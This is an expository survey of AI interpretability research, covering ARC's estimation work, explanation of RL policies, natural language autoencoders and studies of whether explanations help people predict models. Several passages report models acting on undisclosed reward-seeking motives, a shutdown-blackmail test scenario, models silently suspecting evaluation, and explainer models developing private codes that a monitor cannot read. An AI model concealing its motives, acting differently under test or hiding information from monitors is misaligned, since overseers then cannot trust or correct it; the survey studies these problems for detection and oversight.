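Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, so the total is 256 bits.

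Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Recording this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. A closer look shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Since any statement or its negation must be true, the circuit always outputs "true". Checking that every gate fits this pattern takes 23 bits, and no surprise remains. ARC's researcher built the circuit by negating a random half, so there is no further pattern to find.

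ARC's view resembles Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression, but they differ on policies with no short description. On Wilkenfeld's account, such policies are largely beyond understanding. ARC holds that a lookup table is a good enough explanation when nothing has a lower total surprise, because someone with the table would have nothing more to find. This seems right about the explanation, though it is odd to say that someone who has the table understands much.

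### Competing with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. If an inspector tries 25 of the robot's 100 states, her estimate of how often it charges will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and three times out of four she'll miss the quirk. ARC's *Competing with sampling* makes this method the one to beat. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any network, there is an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling, for the same amount of computation. If that computation would pay for N runs of the network, the estimate should satisfy, on average,

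(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) ÷ N

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define formally. Roughly, the estimate has to follow from the network's structure and not from a run of examples. Suppose the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. Someone sampling will guess that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm may count those hundred cases toward its estimate, but can't extend the result to other inputs without a reason in the network's structure.

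ARC is interested in this because of rare disasters. It wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three failures could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

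The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be perhaps as large as the network and just as hard to read, with an algorithm to interpret it. If this works, people will be able to make correct statements about a network's overall behaviour without understanding the network any better than before. ARC accepts this and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

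The best results so far are for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests an algorithm on networks with random weights and four middle layers of 256 units each. The algorithm starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output to within 30 per cent when that output was a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect. But the programs are not yet well optimised and often take longer to run than sampling.

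*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar results from ARC for some purely mathematical problems, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. But the method relies on random weights having so little structure. Training creates specific patterns that the algorithm would have to track, and ARC doesn't yet have a way to find them. *Low probability estimation* covers earlier work on small trained transformers, in which methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the models.

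### Networks with ten, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly trained networks become hard to explain fully. The networks read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has ten parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on the difference between two multiples of the inputs, and the multiples vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, checking which multiple is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the multiples have to be almost equal. They match to within about one part in 2,000, and the remaining gap accounts for the mistakes. The whole explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, and ARC thinks it plausible that training needed about as many bits to select the network. By ARC's standard, that makes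 the explanation a full understanding. The researchers could then write down weights for a network that never makes a mistake.

Researchers more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers. They have not managed to understand one with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but they did work out what five of its 16 hidden units do. Several of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one particular number. This led them to design their own network with 22 hidden units, which is right 99 per cent of the time.

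The new network does the job better than the original, but its builders still couldn't explain the original. Most of the original's units have no counterpart in the new network, and nobody can yet derive the figure of 95.3 per cent from the original's weights as efficiently as by sampling. The new network also doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes, so it shows only that its builders understand the task. Researchers have explained modular addition in larger networks, but ARC doubts that anyone is close to explaining ARC's own networks to this standard.

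### Asking about one pattern in a policy

Someone might want to know about properties other than accuracy. For example, a music service might play the same song in response to a tenth of all requests. There is nothing wrong with the song, so only the pattern needs explaining. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) found in *BXRL* that existing methods for policies explain single actions, single episodes or the whole policy, but don't let users pick out a recurring pattern and ask about it.

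They define a behaviour as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a self-driving car, tailgating could be

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

where π(slow down | o) is the probability that the car slows down in situation o, and the average covers a fixed set of situations in which it is close behind another vehicle. For the robot, needless charging could be the share of the 45 states with b > d in which it charges, which is one in 45.

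Because the set of situations is fixed, an engineer can compute m without running the car on a road, and can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it. Rachum and colleagues describe three existing methods that could use this. One would find which training experiences raised or lowered m. Another would divide m among the features the policy observes, such as the distance to the car ahead. The third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level, like a counterfactual explanation that changes the policy instead of the input. An engineer might learn from this that the car would tailgate much less if it slowed down more often in a few specific situations.

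They have not implemented any of these, so BXRL can be used to state a question precisely but not yet to answer it. They do show that a measure can track something of interest. On a simulated four-lane highway, they chose six situations in which a car had steered or accelerated into a crash, and defined the measure m as the average probability that the car would repeat those actions. The car learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it learned to speed up, and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty. They could explain this change from the rewards alone.

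The result depends heavily on which situations are measured. If someone measures overtaking by whether a car pulls out 20 metres behind another, a car that waits until 10 metres will seem not to overtake. A policy may also behave strangely in situations it never gets into, and that behaviour would still count. The robot's score for needless charging, by contrast, is about 2 per cent when every state counts equally, so an owner who knew only the score wouldn't expect the robot to get stuck at its charger.

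### A small model of what makes a policy succeed

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the total reward and look for its causes. They run a trained policy many times, adding a small random shift to each action, and record what happens. They then fit a model with only two variables. Y is the total reward, and Z is a single cause that summarises everything the policy did and encountered:

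Y = αZ + noise

A computer learns how to calculate Z from the states and actions, and how a shift in the actions should change Z. It adjusts both until the small model responds to the shifts almost as the policy and its environment do. This is a stricter requirement than predicting the reward, because a quantity that is only correlated with success would respond wrongly to the shifts. Kekić and colleagues make Z a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each moment, so a person can see on a chart what helped and when.

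One test of this method used policies that swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but one policy did better starting on the right and swinging clockwise than starting on the left and swinging counterclockwise. Another policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then had to swing it round again. The small model indicated that more force in the opposite direction near the end would help, and the recordings confirmed it.

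The charts for a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis showed that it scored badly when it swung too early, and that it struggled with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The researchers checked this against 400 balls the arm had missed and found that most had passed above the racket or on its outer side.

Each pendulum policy took ten million recorded episodes, so this method still requires running the cases, though people don't have to read them. Other small models may also fit. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems, a perfect reduction is unique apart from its scale and starting point, but their proof requires shifts of every possible size. They conjecture that with a limited range of shifts, infinitely many reductions could fit equally well, like the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

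A reduction could be useful to the owner of the stuck robot. Suppose she occasionally overrides its decisions at random and counts the jobs it does. Each time she makes it work with a full battery at its charger, it does that job and two more before it returns. By fitting a two-variable model to these records, she would find that working with a full battery raises the total, which is the most useful thing she could learn about this robot. She would still have to look inside the network to find out that one unit is responsible, and she couldn't use the two-variable model to predict what the robot will do at b = 5 and d = 6.

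## Text explanations tested by reconstructing internal states

ARC is willing to accept explanations that no person can read. Other researchers want explanations in ordinary English and an automatic way to score them, because nobody has time to judge millions of descriptions by hand. They give each description to a second model and measure how well it can reconstruct what happened inside the first. They thus define a good explanation as one that allows the network's internal activity, rather than its behaviour, to be reproduced.

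### Describing one neuron at a time

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in the language model GPT-2. They gave one model passages that activated a neuron, and it described what the passages had in common. A second model used the description to predict how active the neuron would be in other passages. The closer the predictions came to the neuron's real activity, the higher the description scored. Researchers later used the same approach to label the features of sparse autoencoders.

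As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues warned that this test doesn't distinguish a description of what a neuron does from one of something that merely goes along with it. Suppose someone describes the robot's second unit as "on when the battery is full". In normal use, the battery is full only when the robot has just charged and is still right beside the charger, so the description predicts the unit perfectly. But if somebody carried the fully charged robot five steps away, the unit would be off and the description would be wrong.

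### Turning an activation into text and back

A single neuron is a very small part of what a model computes. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to describe a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Here the compressed form is a piece of English text. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

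1. The verbaliser receives one activation, taken from one layer while the model was reading one word or part of a word. The researchers insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt in the place where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes four or five short descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor reads these descriptions, without access to the activation, and produces a list of numbers.
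3. A program measures the squared distance between this list and the original activation.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never been trained on an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. The two models then trained without reference descriptions. The verbaliser wrote several texts for each activation, and training reinforced those from which the reconstructor best recovered the activation, while the reconstructor learned to recover activations more accurately from the texts.

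The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always produced the average, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

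### What the score rewards

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In the robot example, the two models could learn to write "banana" once for each unit by which the distance exceeds the battery level, and the reconstructor would recover (2, 0) perfectly from "banana banana". They could also write, in good English, that the battery level exceeds the distance whenever the opposite is true, as long as the reconstructor had learned to swap the two back.

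In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some of their verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. They prevented this with a warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the style the verbaliser learned during it. To look for hidden codes in the finished system, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

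The score also takes no account of how much a detail matters to what the model does. Suppose the verbaliser reported only whether the robot's battery level exceeds its distance. That one fact settles the robot's action in 99 states out of 100, but the reconstructor would score only about 0.67. A pair of models that handled the exact difference perfectly, and always treated the second unit as off, would score 0.999, even though the second unit is what keeps the robot stuck at its charger. (Both figures count every state equally and leave out a step in which the researchers scale all activations to the same length.)

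### Editing the text to change the model

Since the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation.

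This worked about half the time. The model wrote of a hunger "like a ferocious mouse", for example, though some endings were incoherent. When the researchers instead replaced the model's activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. In Opus 4.6, then, the reconstruction was accurate enough to steer the activation but not to replace it.

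The added difference might have made the model more likely to write any word connected with mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's texts did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

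Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the difference works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the publicly available version of the model.

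### What the texts have helped people find

The texts have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in their original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

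Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a model to do odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that the system marking its answers supposedly favoured them. An AI auditor then tried to identify this motive. With the verbaliser's texts but without the training data, it succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the texts, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The success rate is low, but because the researchers had planted the motive, they could check whether the auditor's explanation was correct and not merely plausible.

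In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the texts can reveal things a model can't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to guess the age group of a blogger, the period a book dates from, and the native language of a student who had written an essay in English. With almost every phrasing of these questions, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself.

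Anthropic also uses the texts to estimate how often its models suspect a test without mentioning it. In one simulation, a model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown but did not. It gave no sign of suspicion, but the verbaliser's output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The texts indicated such suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Because nobody can observe the suspicion directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests. The texts then mentioned testing less often, or at least no more often.

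### Invented details

The texts contain many false claims. For the couplet about the carrot, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several neighbouring words. They recommend reading the texts for their themes and checking anything important by another method.

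In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though deleting a true claim from a text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

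Lek and colleagues also examined four verbalisers that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge rated more than three-quarters of these verbalisers' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. When one source gave a singer's real name, a verbaliser trained by Lek and colleagues gave three different names, all wrong. But when another model read only the released verbalisers' texts, it picked the source's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A text can therefore be highly informative even if most of its claims are false.

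*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested whether the score favours sensible texts. They gave one verbaliser a warm start on implausible descriptions. It finished training with a score of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a verbaliser with a normal warm start. An AI judge rated only 0.7 per cent of the first verbaliser's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one.

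### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect results like these, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose a verbaliser writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first half alone. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score. They compare the text to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but leaves out what he did on the night of the crime.

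The text "the distance exceeds the battery level by two, so the robot is lonely" identifies the activation (2, 0) perfectly. We can show that the explanation is wrong by raising the battery level to 6, which sends the robot back to work without giving it any company. We couldn't have learned this from the score, which only compares two lists of numbers. Surrogates have much the same problem, since their outputs can match a model's without showing how the model produced them, but here the match is with something inside the network.

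A defender of the method can point to the edit from "reward" to "penalty". Those words were about what the activation meant to the model, and changing them changed both the reconstruction and the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that a word affects the score only through where it moves the reconstruction, so only the change in the model's answers tested the claim about rewards. This seems right, so the best evidence for these texts comes from the same kind of intervention that researchers use to test circuits.

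They also argue that independent checks are hardest to find where people most need them. Researchers could search the training data to find out why a model answered in Russian. But making a test prompt more realistic changes both how artificial it looks and how likely the model is to suspect a test, so an activation that registered only artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way as one that registered suspicion. Researchers know the truth about a hidden motive only when they planted it themselves. The auditing game gives the method something of a track record, but it isn't clear how far that applies to motives nobody planted.

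### True accounts and close rivals

Someone who monitors a model usually wants to know whether a particular account of its internal state is true. Denamganaï pointed out that training never requires the verbaliser to rule out a false account, and tested the consequences on one released verbaliser and reconstructor for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest in direction to the real one was selected.

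The verbaliser's account of an activation was first compared with its accounts of activations from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. Another model then wrote rival accounts that each changed a single claim, such as by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in an account of a user's question about compliance. The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons against these rivals, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. Guessing would win 50 per cent, which is within the 95 per cent confidence interval of 47.1 to 72.8.

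The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction test would therefore tend to score a false account in the verbaliser's own words above a true account in someone else's. This sensitivity to wording doesn't seem to come from a private code, since a typical rewording by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting an account of another conversation did.

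This is a small experiment on one system with one random seed. All the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have caught them by reading it, and the results may not carry over to claims about what a model intends. The judge also had an advantage over a person reading the text, because the judge could compare each account with the real activation.

A more serious problem is that Denamganaï had to assume the verbaliser's original accounts were true. When Lek and colleagues used other texts to test the verbaliser that Anthropic released for the same model, about 93 per cent of its claims lacked support or contradicted the source. Some of the supposedly true accounts were probably false before anyone altered them, and a judge can't be expected to prefer one false claim to another.

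*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, true or not. Dingeto reversed or replaced 1,517 specific claims from a released verbaliser, one at a time, and detected a clear effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. The share may be low partly because the activations contain few specifics. Simple classifiers trained to read them recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. A verbaliser that describes such an activation in detail has to get many of the details from somewhere else.

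Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories and marketplace listings, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Denamganaï found much sign of such codes in larger models, but Dingeto's result shows they can develop in text that looks like ordinary English.

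### Proposed repairs

One weakness of the score is that the reconstructor must give a single answer. Suppose a text gives the size of the difference between the robot's battery level and its distance, but not which is larger. If the difference is five, the first unit's value is either 5 or −5. The reconstructor's best guess is 0, halfway between them, which would also have been its best guess without the text. The text therefore doesn't improve the score on average, even though it rules out all but two values.

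Lek and colleagues try to fix this with a method they call Flow-NLA. They give the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and reward the verbaliser for texts that help to remove the noise. If the noisy value of the first unit is 3, a reconstructor that knows the difference is five can conclude that the real value is probably 5. In their experiments, Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims than ordinary training. A model that read only the texts could still answer questions about the source about equally well:

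| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: ordinary training | Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the source: ordinary training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Most of the claims are still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that the texts are true or that they describe the model's mechanism faithfully.

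Other proposals check more directly whether an explanation is true. Denamganaï suggests training the verbaliser and reconstructor to distinguish true accounts from similar false ones. Šekrst and Geld want reports to list the part of a text that identifies an activation separately from the part that describes its role. Researchers would then edit a claim about the activation's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

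Dingeto proposes changing the model instead of the verbaliser. The method, RECAP, trains the model alongside simple classifiers that must be able to read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial stories and listings, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With a small pretrained language model, the verbaliser was right only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, though a separate classifier could read the facts reliably and catch false claims about them. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance. Like Rudin's advice to use readable models, it is meant to make the model itself easier to explain. A company could apply it to an existing model, as Dingeto did with the pretrained one, but only by training that model further, so the explanations would describe the altered model and not the original.

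Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser both activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions in the text. They also added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the source and penalised false ones. The explanations became considerably more accurate and did better on most tests of usefulness. When they used these rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

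Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction score doesn't always make the texts more useful. After the early stages of training, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems. None of the changes improved results on one test, in which a judge used the texts to decide whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The correct decision depended on how the model would have answered without the hint, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that its activations may contain little information about that.

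## Whether explanations let people and models predict behaviour

A text can score well on reconstruction even if its reader can't predict what the model will do next. Researchers can test this with a simulatability experiment, in which participants predict a model's outputs, study explanations of some of its decisions, and then predict again. The explanations have helped only if these participants improve more than people who studied the same decisions without explanations. Bills and colleagues scored their neuron descriptions similarly, but the predictions were about activity inside the network.

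These experiments are relevant to the reproduction requirement because they measure whether explanations make people better at simulating a model. If Hempel was right that explaining and predicting have the same structure, a good explanation should nearly always help people predict what the model will do. But many explanations have made little difference, and some of the improvements have come from something other than understanding the model.

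### New inputs and changed inputs

Suppose the robot's owner has watched it make 16 decisions and concluded that it charges when b ≤ 4. She would predict its action correctly in 74 of the 100 states. If someone then explains that the robot compares its battery with its distance and charges when b ≤ d, she would be right in 99.

Researchers test two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, the owner predicts what the robot will do in a state she hasn't seen, such as b = 6 and d = 8. In counterfactual simulation, she gets an explanation of one decision and predicts what the robot would do if the input were different. For example, she might learn that the robot charged at b = 3 and d = 5 because its battery was too low for the distance, then predict what it would do if the charger were only two steps away. Counterfactual simulation is a more local test, since she could answer correctly while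 knowing very little about the rest of the policy.

### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both kinds of prediction on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One task used a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used one that guessed from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants saw 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.

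The experiment included four precautions that earlier ones had lacked, at least in combination:

- Participants never saw explanations of the inputs they had to predict, because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for example, approximates a network near one input with a simple weighted sum, and anyone who sees the total can read off the prediction.
- The researchers compared each participant's accuracy with what it had been after studying the same examples unexplained.
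- They chose the test inputs so that participants couldn't do well just by giving the right answer to the task. The network had to be wrong often enough for this to fail.
- Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by explaining only the easy cases.

Two of the five explanation methods clearly improved some predictions. LIME raised accuracy on predictions about income by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. A method that explains each decision by pointing to a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points, from about 63 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points and 1 to 18 points. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons of this kind, and we would expect about one to be statistically significant at the usual threshold even if none of the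 methods worked.

Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. They gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods, which improved their predictions about income by only a third of a percentage point.

Participants who predict first without explanations and then with them may improve because they have had more practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by giving different people different explanations. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. One group saw no highlighting. Another saw highlighting that marked eye-catching parts of the image but had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw highlighting during the test.

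They measured an explanation's utility by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by the accuracy of people who hadn't. The owner's accuracy rose from 74 to 99 per cent, so her explanation would have a utility of 1.34. The highest utility in the experiment was also 1.34, for a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. After three rounds of training, people who had seen highlighting from a method called GradCAM predicted this classifier's answers 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen no highlighting. People who had seen the irrelevant highlighting did no better than those who had seen none.

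The best methods helped less with a classifier that identified leaves, where their utility was 1.13. On a set of ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified, no method scored above 1.00. Snow behind a dog is easy to spot once it is highlighted. But if the highlighting covers the animal itself, a viewer still has to work out what about the animal mattered.

Standard measures of how faithful the highlighting was did not predict whether it would help people. Colin and colleagues found that measures of how complicated the highlighting looked and how hard it was to tell which feature it pointed to predicted this better. They argue that a useful explanation has to be faithful enough not to mislead people and simple enough for them to apply.

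### Matching an image with sliders

A prediction test can also go wrong when participants find a way to answer without thinking about the model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied models that turn a short list of numbers into an image or a curve, and compared two tests of whether people understood what each number did.

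In interactive reconstruction, users move sliders, one for each number in a model's representation, until the model's output matches a target. The sliders controlled shape, size, rotation and position in one model of simple shapes, but had no clear meaning in another, an ordinary autoencoder. Users matched the target 75 per cent of the time with the first model and 15 per cent with the second. For models that drew curves, the corresponding figures were 83 and 34 per cent.

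In the other test, users looked at an output and guessed whether one hidden number was low, medium or high, with examples of each beside it. One version of this test with the curves gave the opposite result. Users were right 81 per cent of the time about the autoencoder, which nobody could make sense of, and only 65 per cent of the time about the clear model. They were comparing pictures without asking what the number did, which one of them called "visual matching". They did worse on the clear model because a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks the same as one that has hardly shifted, so people who understood the number could still confuse low with high.

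Some users also passed the reconstruction test without understanding. They nudged one slider after another and kept whatever improved the match, much as training adjusts a network. One participant found this so easy that she thought she could hold a conversation while doing it. Ross and colleagues could distinguish this method from understanding by recording how people moved the sliders and how long they took. Trial and error was slow, while someone who knew what the sliders meant could set each of them once. Since people can reproduce an output without understanding, how they do it is better evidence of understanding than whether they succeed.

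### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, but their explanations may not be correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these explanations help someone predict what the model will do. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to resign, and had them explain their answers. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer about a similar case, both with and without the explanation. The similar cases came from the same real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.

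The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. A gain of ten points means more if the predictor was already right 80 per cent of the time than if it was right 50 per cent of the time, because there was less room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

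An improvement from 80 to 90 per cent is a normalised gain of 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for an improvement from 50 to 60. The robot's owner, who went from 74 to 99, would score 96 per cent. The language models' explanations scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, so the best of them eliminated about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Explanations from one model, Qwen3-32B, scored 35.6 per cent, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could have scored only 77.8 per cent for that model.

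These averages include some very misleading explanations. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one case, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of moral dilemmas like this one had an average normalised gain of only 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes diagnoses.

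An explanation might also help simply because it is sensible, whether or not it describes what the model did. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The results were nearly as good:

| Models explained | Normalised gain: own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
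| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasise that models' own explanations did better in all five families, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. This seems plausible, but the differences are small. Explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit can't be due to such information. These explanations could still be partly true, since two models that reach the same diagnosis may well do so for similar reasons.

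### People gain less than models do

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar experiment with people. Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation on that question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted once before reading GPT-4's explanation and again afterwards.

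The explanations raised participants' confidence much more than their accuracy. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be luck. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a general criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and thought it settled how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

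Language models that made the same kind of prediction appeared to benefit far more. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the models answering more often, since they could reply that they had too little information to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Models are cheap to use as predictors and don't tire, but their scores can't replace people's.

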